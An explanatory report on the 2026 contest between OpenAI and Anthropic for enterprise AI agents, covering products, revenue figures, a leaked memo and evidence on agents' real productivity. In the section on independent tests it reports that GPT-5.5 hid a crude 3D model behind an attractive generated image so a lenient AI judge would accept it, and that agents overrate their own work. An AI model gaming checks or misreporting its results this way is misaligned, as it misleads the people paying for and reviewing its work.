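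Anthropic first offered Cowork only to subscribers on plans that cost $100 or $200 a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). It opened Cowork to the $20 plan on January 16 and to its Team and Enterprise plans on January 23. A week later it added plugins, which can connect Cowork to outside applications (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic debuts Claude Cowork plugins to help users automate more tasks*). Anthropic's own plugins covered fields such as marketing and law, and Reuters blamed the legal plugin for the fall in software shares that week.

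OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex around February 2. VentureBeat described the app as part of an effort to win users from Anthropic and the coding tool Cursor, and reported that more than a million developers had used Codex in the previous month.

On February 4 the two companies argued about advertising. OpenAI had said it would put ads in cheaper versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic promised to keep Claude ad-free and released four commercials that mocked ads in chatbots, two of them for that Sunday's Super Bowl. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest" and said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people".

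The dispute had little direct effect on business customers because, as Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* pointed out, OpenAI had already said that Enterprise subscriptions would not carry ads. But *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) connected the dispute to the two companies' race to own AI agents.

The next day, February 5, OpenAI released Frontier and GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In a test version for developers, the new Claude model could take in up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once. Anthropic also introduced teams of agents that work together on large projects, and put Claude into PowerPoint, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Opus 4.6 with 1 million-token context support* (2026). Fortune (2026) wrote that the agent teams might be the greatest threat to companies such as Salesforce and Microsoft, which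 were trying to sell their own agent platforms to their customers.

Both new models reportedly set a record on Terminal-Bench, a test of how well a model uses the command line. Anthropic had compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2 on some other tests of practical work, so part of its comparison was out of date within hours.

The companies were also competing for investors' money. Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round on February 12 at a valuation of $380 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Anthropic also let employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares that month. OpenAI announced Amazon's investment two weeks after Anthropic's round closed, and in March it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to iAfrica.

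Both companies then prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic sent US regulators a confidential draft of its registration statement (Form S-1) on June 1, and OpenAI announced its own draft a week later. Frontier's launch fits well with Fortune's (2026) account that the two had spent much of the past year releasing models to attract business customers and justify their "lofty valuations".

### Why each needed business customers

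Gizmodo's *OpenAI Enters a New Frontier* reported in February that only about 5% of OpenAI's more than 900 million users had a paid plan. Businesses brought in about 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, expected that share to reach 50% by the end of the year. In her public note on April 8, Dresser put the share from businesses at "more than 40%".

Claude had a much smaller audience than ChatGPT. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini. Anthropic relied mainly on businesses, which provided more than 80% of its revenue according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* and about 85% according to the investment site InterCapital. Both revenue figures date from around June.

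Anthropic was probably ahead with businesses before its total revenue passed OpenAI's. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $5.7 billion, judging by its second-quarter revenue and growth rate, and Anthropic $4.7 billion. If businesses supplied 40% of OpenAI's revenue and 80% of Anthropic's, OpenAI earned about $2.3 billion from them and Anthropic about $3.8 billion. The estimate is rough, partly because the companies count revenue differently.

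Several firms estimated the companies' market shares, and some had a financial interest in the results. The investment firm Menlo Ventures gave OpenAI 27% of the enterprise market and put Anthropic first, according to Gizmodo. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Menlo surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies and is an investor in Anthropic. Menlo therefore profits if other people believe Anthropic is winning, though that does not make its numbers wrong.

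Andreessen Horowitz, another investment firm, found that 44% of enterprises were using Anthropic in production, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic had also gained more share since May 2025 than any other leading lab. This is stronger evidence of Anthropic's rise than Menlo's survey, because Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. But a company can use both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the 44% is not Anthropic's market share.

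Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April, based on data from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense-tracking software. Ramp's records of what its customers buy are more reliable than survey answers, but they cover only companies that use Ramp. A firm with one $20 subscription also counts the same as a bank that spends millions.

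None of these sources is both neutral and complete, but in all of them Anthropic was either gaining on OpenAI or already ahead. This is almost certainly why OpenAI wanted a new product for large companies in February.

### An agent on the desk or a layer above them all

Suppose a clerk at the office-supplies firm wants to know which supplier's chairs arrive broken most often. With Cowork, she can put the photographs and delivery notes in a folder and ask for a spreadsheet. She doesn't need an engineer and might have an answer the same afternoon. At current prices, a Claude Team plan for ten clerks costs $250 a month if the firm pays monthly.

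This is a good way to start selling to a company because each employee can cheaply test whether the agent helps. If it does, the company gives the agent more work and pays more. Anthropic had already sold to programmers this way, and Axios credited Claude Code and Cowork with making it a serious supplier to engineering teams and lawyers.

But the clerk has solved the problem only for herself. A colleague might sort the same photographs using a different definition of "broken", and neither of them would have a refund agent that works overnight with its own account and a $200 limit.

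Frontier is meant to solve these problems from the top down. A company connects its systems and defines its terms once, and every later agent benefits. Dresser wrote in her April note that other products "embed agents within a single product or environment", while Frontier's agents could move across a company's systems. This argument is stronger for companies with more agents.

With Frontier, a company has to do the hardest work before it sees much benefit. A shared definition of "active customer" might save a company with ten agents weeks of confusion, but it saves almost nothing if the company has one agent that makes spreadsheets. A company also has to be fairly sure it wants agents before it pays engineers to connect its systems, and a cheap tool that employees already like is one of the best ways to become sure. For that reason, Anthropic's approach was probably better suited to early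 2026, even if large companies eventually need something like Frontier.

Greg Osuri, who runs the software company Overclock Labs, told Axios that OpenAI's wide focus had brought it early success but was "coming back to bite them". OpenAI was building a consumer chatbot, an advertising business, a browser and a coding agent, while Anthropic concentrated on models that businesses would pay for.

Axios reported no evidence from Osuri beyond his opinion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the first half of 2026 had been quite difficult, according to Sina (2026), a Chinese report of his remarks. His comment fits Osuri's view but doesn't show that breadth caused the difficulty.

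Friar gave another explanation in November, according to Yang (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. She said Anthropic's success had taught OpenAI the value of selling through several cloud companies, and that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had held it back. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, which gives some support to this explanation. The explanation is also convenient for OpenAI, because it puts much of the blame on an old contract.

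The two approaches have since moved closer together. OpenAI now has ChatGPT Work and dots for individual employees. Anthropic began merging Cowork with ordinary Claude chat in September, and it sells Claude Managed Agents, a beta service that runs longer jobs for developers. They choose the model, instructions, tools and permissions, and pay $0.08 for each hour an agent is active, plus the usual charge for the model. An agent active for 176 hours in a month would add about $14. Sacra describes the service as a way to run agents built on Claude, not to oversee agents from other vendors, so it replaces only part of what OpenAI promised with Frontier.

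### Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and Amazon

OpenAI and Anthropic make strong models, but other companies control the software and data that agents need. Each of those companies also wants to manage the agents.

**Microsoft** makes the office software many companies use and the identity software that checks their employees' logins. Agent 365, its product for managing agents, is the closest match to Frontier's dashboard. If the planned link with specialist dots works, a company could supervise OpenAI's agents from Agent 365 and might see less need for Frontier.

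**Google** can put its Gemini models into its Workspace office software, the Chrome browser and Android phones, and it runs them on its own chips. In October 2025 it announced Gemini Enterprise, which lets companies build agents and oversee them in one place. Axios thought Google's existing relationships with large companies gave it an advantage over OpenAI. Menlo found that Google's share of the enterprise market had nearly doubled in a year. Google also profits from Anthropic's growth, as an investor and as one of its largest suppliers of computing power.

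Salesforce holds its customers' sales and service records, so its Agentforce platform is convenient for agents that mostly use those records. Companies have less reason to use it for agents that also need invoices, payroll and delivery data. Salesforce has hedged with an Anthropic stake that Sacra values at about $5 billion.

Amazon rents out the servers that many companies' software runs on. OpenAI's Managed Agents, still in preview, run by default on Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore. Amazon also sells Anthropic's Claude and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, it raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion, according to AllMind.

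The large cloud companies can therefore do well whichever lab wins. Fried (2026) observed in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic pays them for computing and also pays a fee on sales through their marketplaces. They have less reason than OpenAI to push a customer towards one lab's agents.

### The leaked memo

Dresser was much blunter in an internal second-quarter strategy memo that The Verge obtained in April. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products*, she wanted Frontier to become the default platform for business agents. She wrote that deeper integration would raise switching costs, and that each workflow on the platform would make OpenAI harder to remove. This, she wrote, was how the company would "move from product vendor to operating infrastructure."

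OpenAI publicly sold Frontier on its openness to other companies' software and agents. The memo confirms that lock-in was also part of the plan, which matters to any customer negotiating the right to export its agents' memories. The two are compatible, since a platform can be open and still be hard to leave.

Dresser also attacked Anthropic directly, writing that it had built its story on "fear, restriction, and the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". She conceded that its early focus on coding had given it a head start, but argued that this focus would become a weakness as other departments adopted AI. She said customers were already getting slower, less reliable service because Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power.

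At the time, Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of $30 billion, meaning it would take in that much in a year if sales continued at their current pace. Dresser's most specific charge was that this figure was about $8 billion too high because of how Anthropic counted sales through Amazon and Google.

Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude usage through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $25. Anthropic could record $100 of revenue and a $25 expense, or $75 of revenue. It keeps $75 either way, but the first method makes its reported revenue a third larger. US accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company is really making the sale. Dresser said OpenAI used the second method for Microsoft's share.

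The Decoder did not include a reply from Anthropic and noted that nobody outside the companies could verify the claims. Readers can check some of them against Anthropic's S-1, published in October and updated in November.

Dresser was right that the companies count differently. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It is still unclear whether the difference was really $8 billion.

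She also had a point about computing power. Anthropic disclosed that it had sometimes asked cloud providers for more capacity than they would supply (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, which was the main reason its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

Her prediction about Anthropic's narrow focus has been less accurate. In the quarter she wrote the memo, Anthropic's revenue grew 144% and OpenAI's grew 18%.

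### The contest in autumn 2026

The table shows both companies' revenue for 2026 as they count it. The first figure for OpenAI is the estimate from its growth rate.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's revenue as a multiple of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | About $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 0.8 |
| April to June | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 1.7 |
| July to September | $10 billion | $17.0 billion | 1.7 |

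OpenAI had been falling behind Anthropic, but in the third quarter its revenue grew by nearly 50%, slightly faster than Anthropic's 47%. The ratio between their revenues barely changed, and Anthropic's lead widened from about $5 billion to $7 billion.

Dresser's objection does not reverse the order. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue were too high by the same proportion she alleged in April, the corrected figure would be:

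**$17.0 billion × 22 ÷ 30 ≈ $12.5 billion**

That is still a quarter more than OpenAI's. Anthropic's finances were also stronger. It had an operating loss of $567 million, but a profit by its own adjusted measure. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue.

Brockman said at a conference on November 4 that OpenAI's enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter and its annualized revenue had risen 70%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Annualized revenue rose faster than the quarter's total because it reflects the pace of sales at the end of September, when they were highest. Businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, according to the same article.

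Six days later, Friar described the split as half and half. She also said that consumer revenue had grown 20% from the previous quarter. Her figures fit the totals:

**April to June: $2.45 billion from businesses + $4.25 billion from consumers = $6.7 billion**

**July to September: $4.9 billion from businesses + $5.1 billion from consumers = $10 billion**

So businesses accounted for about three-quarters of OpenAI's growth in the third quarter. But by the same calculation, they provided only about 37% of its second-quarter revenue, less than the 40% Dresser reported in April. OpenAI's business revenue seems to have hardly grown that spring, so the doubling began from a weak quarter. OpenAI may also have changed what it counts as enterprise revenue.

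Anthropic was still well ahead with business customers. If they still provided 80% of its revenue, it earned about $13.6 billion from them in the third quarter, nearly three times as much as OpenAI did. Subtracting Dresser's full adjustment would leave about $9 billion.

In the year to September 30, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, including over 1,900 that brought in at least $1 million. Half the companies in the Fortune 500 pay it $100,000 a year, according to Fried, yet they spend less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it. That small share could mean Anthropic has plenty of room to grow, but such a small expense may also be easy to move elsewhere.

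Anthropic's customers have a lot of freedom to leave. About 80% of its revenue depends on how much they use its models, and many have made no long-term commitment. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, a maker of contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal. OpenAI faces a similar conflict with Frontier partners such as Sierra and Decagon.

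Paying by usage can also produce alarming bills. An AI consultant told Axios in June that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. OpenAI has tried to benefit from worries about cost by cutting prices. Anthropic has cut prices too, and estimated that this lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

OpenAI's advantage is still its reach. Besides its huge free audience, it had more than 100 million subscribers in November, according to Yang. Friar said OpenAI's products for small and medium-sized businesses had grown more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined.

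Investors have valued both companies at more than $1 trillion. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on November 19 and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027 and was raising money privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

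### Did Frontier contribute to the recovery?

There is no public evidence that Frontier contributed to OpenAI's revenue growth. Friar credited coding and cybersecurity products, and the introduction of dots into companies. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times cited new models, price cuts and a greater focus on agents. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credited newer models and enterprise products. Frontier is an enterprise product for agents, so it could be part of the last two explanations, but none of these accounts singles it out.

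Executives' explanations are not very precise. OpenAI announced dots on September 29, a day before the quarter ended, so dots can hardly have added to that quarter's revenue. Friar may have been describing OpenAI's momentum in November more than its third-quarter sales.

The timing also counts against a large effect from Frontier. OpenAI's business revenue hardly changed in Frontier's first full quarter on the market. It jumped in the summer, after OpenAI had released several other products and models. But large companies can take months to install a platform, so some customers that signed up in February may have started spending heavily only in the third quarter.

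To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish how many companies use Frontier and how much they spent before and after adopting it, preferably alongside spending by similar companies that did not adopt it. Even then, some revenue would be hard to attribute, because Frontier's agents use the same models that OpenAI sells through its API, and Frontier's customers may also buy ChatGPT Enterprise. If an agent State Farm built in Frontier led it to spend more on the API or ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI could record the extra revenue under either product.

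## Is there evidence that AI coworkers do the work?

OpenAI's growing sales are some evidence that its agents are useful, since companies probably wouldn't keep buying agents that did nothing for them. But sales do not measure how often an agent does a job correctly or how much time people spend checking its work. OpenAI published a few results that give more direct evidence when it launched Frontier, and customers and outside researchers have added others since.

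### The results in the launch post

OpenAI reported four results from unnamed customers. Three of the results predate Frontier, so they are evidence about OpenAI's older agents and the engineers who installed them.

OpenAI says agents at a manufacturer cut "production optimization work" from six weeks to one day, but it did not explain what the work included. The six weeks could include only a few days of actual work, with the rest spent passing a plan through several departments, while the one day could count only the agents' running time. It is also unclear whether the new plans were as good as the old ones, or whether the comparison covers one project or many.

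An investment company gave its salespeople over 90% more time to spend with customers. That increase would turn five hours a week into about nine and a half, or 20 hours into 38. Since 38 hours is nearly a whole working week, the salespeople probably spent little time with customers before. OpenAI did not publish the starting figure or say whether the extra time brought in any business.

OpenAI's largest claim is that agents helped an energy producer raise output by "up to 5%", worth over $1 billion in revenue. The sum is plausible for a company with sales of about $20 billion. But "up to" describes the best case, perhaps one site or one month, and output also depends on maintenance, weather and new equipment. OpenAI would have to compare similar sites with and without agents to show that the agents caused the increase. TechTarget wrote that the producer gained the billion "thanks to" agents,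 which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's "helped".

OpenAI described the fourth case in the most detail. Engineers at a hardware company took about four hours to find out why a test had failed, and AI coworkers that searched logs, documents and code reduced this to a few minutes. The figures are hard to fit together, though. OpenAI wrote that millions of tests failed, but also that engineers spent "thousands of hours" a year looking for causes. If they spent 8,000 hours:

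**8,000 hours ÷ 4 hours per failure = 2,000 failures**

The engineers must have investigated only a tiny share of the failures, unless one investigation often explained thousands of them. If they did investigate so few, the agents may be most useful for examining failures nobody had time for. But the agents identify only the "most likely" cause, which an engineer still has to confirm, and a wrong answer leads that engineer to investigate the wrong cause. OpenAI did not publish how often the agents were right. On the day Frontier launched, OpenAI described the problem as already solved, so the work may have used an early version of the platform or not used it at all.

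OpenAI's product page was no more precise in November. The company claimed "billion-dollar impact" for customers in five industries, and one example was a manufacturer using simulations to "optimize $1B+ in CapEx". That figure is the size of the manufacturer's investment budget, not the amount saved.

### The worker survey

The launch post's claim that AI helped 75% of enterprise workers do new tasks comes from OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), which appeared two months before Frontier. OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. The new tasks included automating spreadsheets and reviewing code. These workers were using AI tools themselves, so the figure provides little evidence about agents that do a whole job on their own.

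Answers like these are good evidence that workers find the tools useful and try new things with them, but weak evidence that the work is correct, especially on tasks that are new to them. A marketing employee who has never programmed can tell that her first program runs, but she may not notice that it counts some customers twice. OpenAI also did not publish the wording of the question or the share of workers who answered, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to reply.

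Workers said AI saved them an average of 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used it. Those who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits as those who reported saving nothing. OpenAI concluded that the benefits grow with use. It could equally be that some people, such as programmers, have more work that suits AI, so they both use it more and save more time. In that case, other workers would not necessarily save as much time by using it more.

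The report's case studies show how much the comparison matters. The home-improvement chain Lowe's found that online visitors who used its AI assistant were more than twice as likely to buy something, but a person who asks which paint suits a bathroom probably already intends to buy paint. The job site Indeed ran experiments comparing AI-written explanations of why a job suited someone with its usual matching. The explanations increased started applications by 20% and later successes, such as interviews and hires, by 13%. Indeed's smaller numbers are much more convincing, although neither company was testing an AI coworker.

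### What named customers report

HP offers the most specific figures of any company known to use Frontier. In a June article, OpenAI (2026) wrote that one HP engineer handled 122 pull requests (proposed changes to code) across 43 projects within weeks. A security team fixed several bugs in a day, work it estimated could have taken up to a month. HP's security staff gained roughly 82 hours a week, about two people's working time, though OpenAI calls this a "directional estimate".

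OpenAI credited its models with the first two results and ChatGPT with the third. Frontier appears in the article mostly as the system that would manage HP's agents as the company moved beyond pilots. So HP had good early experience with OpenAI's tools and thought well enough of Frontier to expand its use, but these figures do not measure what Frontier added.

State Farm was at an even earlier stage at the launch. Park (2026), in *State Farm® Advances AI Vision Through Collaboration with OpenAI*, wrote that the insurer was "just beginning to explore this relationship". PYMNTS's *State Farm Bets on AI to Take Back Number One* describes two later tools for the company's human sales agents. An assistant called Navi gives them faster access to quotes and policy details, and another tool summarizes each household's concerns before a conversation. OpenAI is a named partner in the program. An assistant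 for customers reporting car damage sounds more like an AI coworker, but it was still a pilot. State Farm's new contracts will require its sales agents to use AI every day, so heavy use will no longer be a sign that they find it helpful.

Uber rolled out ChatGPT Work to more than 30,000 employees in October after a pilot with 1,000, so it was presumably satisfied with the pilot. OpenAI called this Uber's first company-wide deployment of an agent platform for knowledge work. It had named Uber as an early adopter of Frontier eight months earlier, so any use Uber had made of Frontier was evidently narrower. When OpenAI named Intuit and Thermo Fisher at Frontier's launch, it gave no results for either company.

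BBVA has reported more than most companies. According to Zhao, one of OpenAI's engineers helped it redesign a credit-risk tool, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. The share of wrong results fell by at least half. This before-and-after comparison would mean more if BBVA had explained what counts as accurate and how many cases it tested. At 80% accuracy, the tool could be very useful to an analyst who checks every result, but a bank could not let it approve loans alone.

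BBVA's other figures come from ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI says employees save nearly three hours a week on routine tasks. In Mexico, a chatbot answers more than 9,000 questions a year about who may sign for a company, which freed the equivalent of three full-time employees. If each works 1,700 hours a year, that comes to 34 minutes per question, which is believable for a legal query. The chatbot draws on answers BBVA's lawyers have already approved, so its job is much easier than analyzing credit risk.

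### What "resolved" means on a support line

Customer service has produced the most figures for agents that deal with people directly. OpenAI reported in July that Presence resolved 75% of incoming issues on the company's own English-language phone line without human help. Handoffs to people fell by 15 percentage points during ten days of tuning, so if they ended at 25%, they had started at 40%.

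Other companies report lower rates. In OpenAI's 2025 report, the voice agent from the software company Intercom resolved 53% of calls, and the insurer Oscar Health's chatbot handled 39% of messages about benefits without human help. Presence's higher rate does not show that it works better, because telling a caller how to cancel ChatGPT is easier than helping one dispute a hospital bill.

The companies may also define success differently, and a caller can avoid a handoff but still get the wrong answer. In June, OpenAI (2026) reported a 90% completion rate for an agent that takes accident claims by phone at the insurer Travelers. A completed claim means that the customer reached the end of the process, but the agent may still have recorded the accident incorrectly. For the office-supplies firm, a better measure would be the share of customers who received the right refund and did not have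 to write again.

### Independent tests of office work

Outside tests avoid some of these problems because every agent gets the same jobs and someone else grades them. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, from data analysis to architecture and video. Half had taken more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $633. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's to judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

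That result is badly out of date. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with others on several tests of office work. The table shows the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the best score on each test. The table leaves out OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, for which Anthropic gives no scores.

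| Test | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra | Best model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 20.8% | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 41.4% | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work, scored against a list of criteria | 52.0% | 66.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Computer use, partial set | 79.5% | 89.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

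A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence that agents can do some professional work. But the best agent still fails on more than half of the freelance projects and nearly half of the business workflows, so these scores don't show that a company can let agents work unsupervised.

The projects in the Remote Labor Index also differ from an AI coworker's job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with people, and every project came with all the files it needed. A refund agent has to find information in several systems and may have to ask the customer a question, but it never has to design a ring or animate an advertisement. A company could reasonably expect a much higher success rate on refunds than on freelance projects, though it would have to test this.

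Failures also cost money. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 of computing for each of Fable 5's projects. If every attempt had used the full amount, the cost of each acceptable result would have been:

**$150 ÷ 0.158 ≈ $949**

That is more than the average freelancer charged, even before counting the time spent checking which results were acceptable. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit. The same budget would give about $363 at Fable 5.2's success rate. Any comparison with human labor should include the cost of failed attempts.

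The center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, a test relevant to Frontier's evaluation loop. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had covered up a crude 3D model with an attractive picture from an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model in the right software. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so a company could use one to compare two versions of an agent, but it is too lenient to determine whether an agent is good enough to work without supervision.

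### Usage, and experiments inside companies

OpenAI's economists have studied how businesses use its models in much more depth than what businesses gain from them. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Mokski and Sarkar examined whether improvement on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, goes with more use of "frontier" models (the most advanced models, not the Frontier platform). The correlation across 19 kinds of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Squared, that means gains on the test account for about 12% of the differences in growth between departments. Better scores therefore only weakly predict where use will grow, and use is only a rough sign of value.

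*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of people using Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that the median employee in a legal job at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output in June as in the previous November. This is a large change in how people work, but more AI output does not necessarily mean that more legal work gets done, and lawyers may also have more to read.

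A company can measure what agents add by giving them to randomly chosen workers and comparing those workers with the rest. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) summarizes similar earlier research on AI for writing, customer support and programming. Average gains were sizable but varied a lot with the task and the worker's experience. In the paper's own trial, identity administrators got an agent that suggests or improves access rules. The trial measured both speed and accuracy, so a fast but inaccurate agent would not look like a success.

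Alibaba has run a much larger experiment on something close to an AI coworker. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial in August 2024 with 647 randomly selected customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. For two weeks everyone worked without an AI agent. For the next 17 days, workers in one group supervised the agent on eligible chats and handled the rest themselves. Alibaba paid workers for eligible chats whether or not the agent handled them, so they had less reason to keep work away from it.

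The agent in that trial is more than two years old, so the trial's design is a better guide for a company today than the agent's performance. Alibaba tested people and software working together, as they would on the job. It gave the agent to all its service workers the day after the trial ended, before there was time for a full analysis.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an earlier Alibaba experiment with an assistant that only suggested replies. The experiment covered 5,940 new service workers and about 2.56 million chats over four weeks. Customers rated only about 390,000 chats, or one in every six or seven. A company that judges its agent by customer ratings alone would likewise have no data on most conversations, and the customers who leave ratings may be unusually pleased or angry.

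### Why a capable agent can fail at a long job

An agent that is nearly always right can still be unreliable when a job has many steps. Suppose a job has 50 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If errors are independent, meaning that one does not make another more or less likely, and nobody corrects them, the chance of success is:

**0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, or 61%**

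If the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to:

**0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%**

On a long job, a difference of less than one percentage point in success rate per step can separate an agent that fails 40% of the time from one that fails 5% of the time. A supervisor watching a few steps would not notice the difference. Short jobs are affected much less. At 99% per step, an eight-step refund succeeds 92% of the time, which may help explain why so many early successes with agents come from customer support.

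Checks can make up for much of the unreliability. Suppose the 99% agent has a check after each step that catches nine out of ten errors. The agent could correct each error the check catches and continue, or stop and give the job to a clerk, who we assume gets it right. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 jobs.

| Set-up | Agent finishes correctly | Clerk finishes | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
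| No check | 605 | 0 | 395 |
| Agent corrects the errors caught | 951 | 0 | 49 |
| Clerk takes over when the check catches an error | 605 | 355 | 40 |

Correction leaves the clerk with 355 fewer jobs than escalation but produces nine more wrong results, so it is the better choice when mistakes do little harm. Escalation makes more sense when mistakes are serious or the agent can't be trusted to fix them. For example, if the agent has already paid the wrong customer, catching the error afterwards is too late.

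If the check also raised a false alarm on 1% of correct steps, it would interrupt 39% of the jobs the agent would otherwise have completed perfectly. This is another reason to save checks for the steps that matter most, such as payments.

Real errors are rarely independent. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps, 1,000 jobs of 50 steps each will contain about 500 errors. If the errors are independent, they spoil about 395 jobs. If they cluster in difficult jobs, with five errors in each, they spoil only 100, and the success rate rises from about 60% to 90%. But related errors can also make review less reliable, because a reviewing agent that uses the same model may misread an ambiguous refund policy in the same way and approve the mistake.

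The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work and that adding a separate critic agent improved the results. BBVA likewise uses agents to check other agents' output. Like a human supervisor, a critic agent should look in the billing software and not just at the first agent's summary.

The center's results also show the limits of this arithmetic, because agents did not do worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer. Agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs in minutes. The hours a job takes a person are a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong, and a company cannot use them alone to tell which jobs are safe to hand over.

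### How a company could measure its own agent

Even OpenAI has no universal formula for the return on an AI project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth*. A company can still measure one job quite well if it starts measuring before the agent begins work.

For a baseline, the office-supplies firm would first spend a month recording how long clerks take on each refund ticket, how often they get one wrong, and how many customers write again about the same problem. Then it would assign new tickets at random, half to clerks alone and half to the agent backed up by clerks. Alibaba randomized workers, but a firm with ten clerks has too few for that. Both groups would run at the same time because refunds in January, after the holidays, may be harder than refunds in November.

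A ticket that the agent passes to a clerk must still be counted in the agent's group. If the firm counted only the tickets the agent finished, the hard cases would count against the clerks and the agent's results would look too good. A reviewer who does not know which group handled a ticket should then check the result against the order, the policy and the payment.

In this invented example, clerks working alone take 12 minutes per ticket and make errors on 2% of tickets. The agent closes 75% of its group's tickets without help, and a clerk spends two minutes reviewing each of those. The other 25% are harder than average and take a clerk 15 minutes each. The error rate in the agent's group is 4%. The firm pays clerks $30 an hour, each error costs it $60, and the agent costs $1 per ticket to run.

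| Per 1,000 tickets | Clerks alone | Agent with clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent resolving tickets | 200 hours | 62.5 hours |
| Time spent reviewing the agent | None | 25 hours |
| Cost of clerks' time | $6,000 | $2,625 |
| Cost of errors | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Running cost of the agent | None | $1,000 |
| Total | $7,200 | $6,025 |

The agent closes 75% of tickets, but clerks' hours fall by only 56%. The total cost falls by 16%, or $1,175 per 1,000 tickets. If engineers charged $100,000 to set up the agent, the firm would need about 85,000 tickets to recover the money. At 300 tickets a day, that would take 284 working days, or more than a year.

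The saving depends heavily on the cost of an error, and disappears if each one costs $120 instead of $60. The firm should therefore count the clerk's time spent fixing errors and the customers it loses, as well as the money paid out by mistake. If a supplier reports only how many tickets its agent closes, the firm can't tell whether the agent saves money, because that figure leaves out the cost of errors.

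The trial also has to be large enough. With 200 tickets in each group, the firm would expect about four errors from the clerks and eight from the agent, but chance could easily produce that difference. With 1,000 tickets in each group, 20 errors from the clerks and 40 from the agent would be fairly good evidence that the agent is worse.

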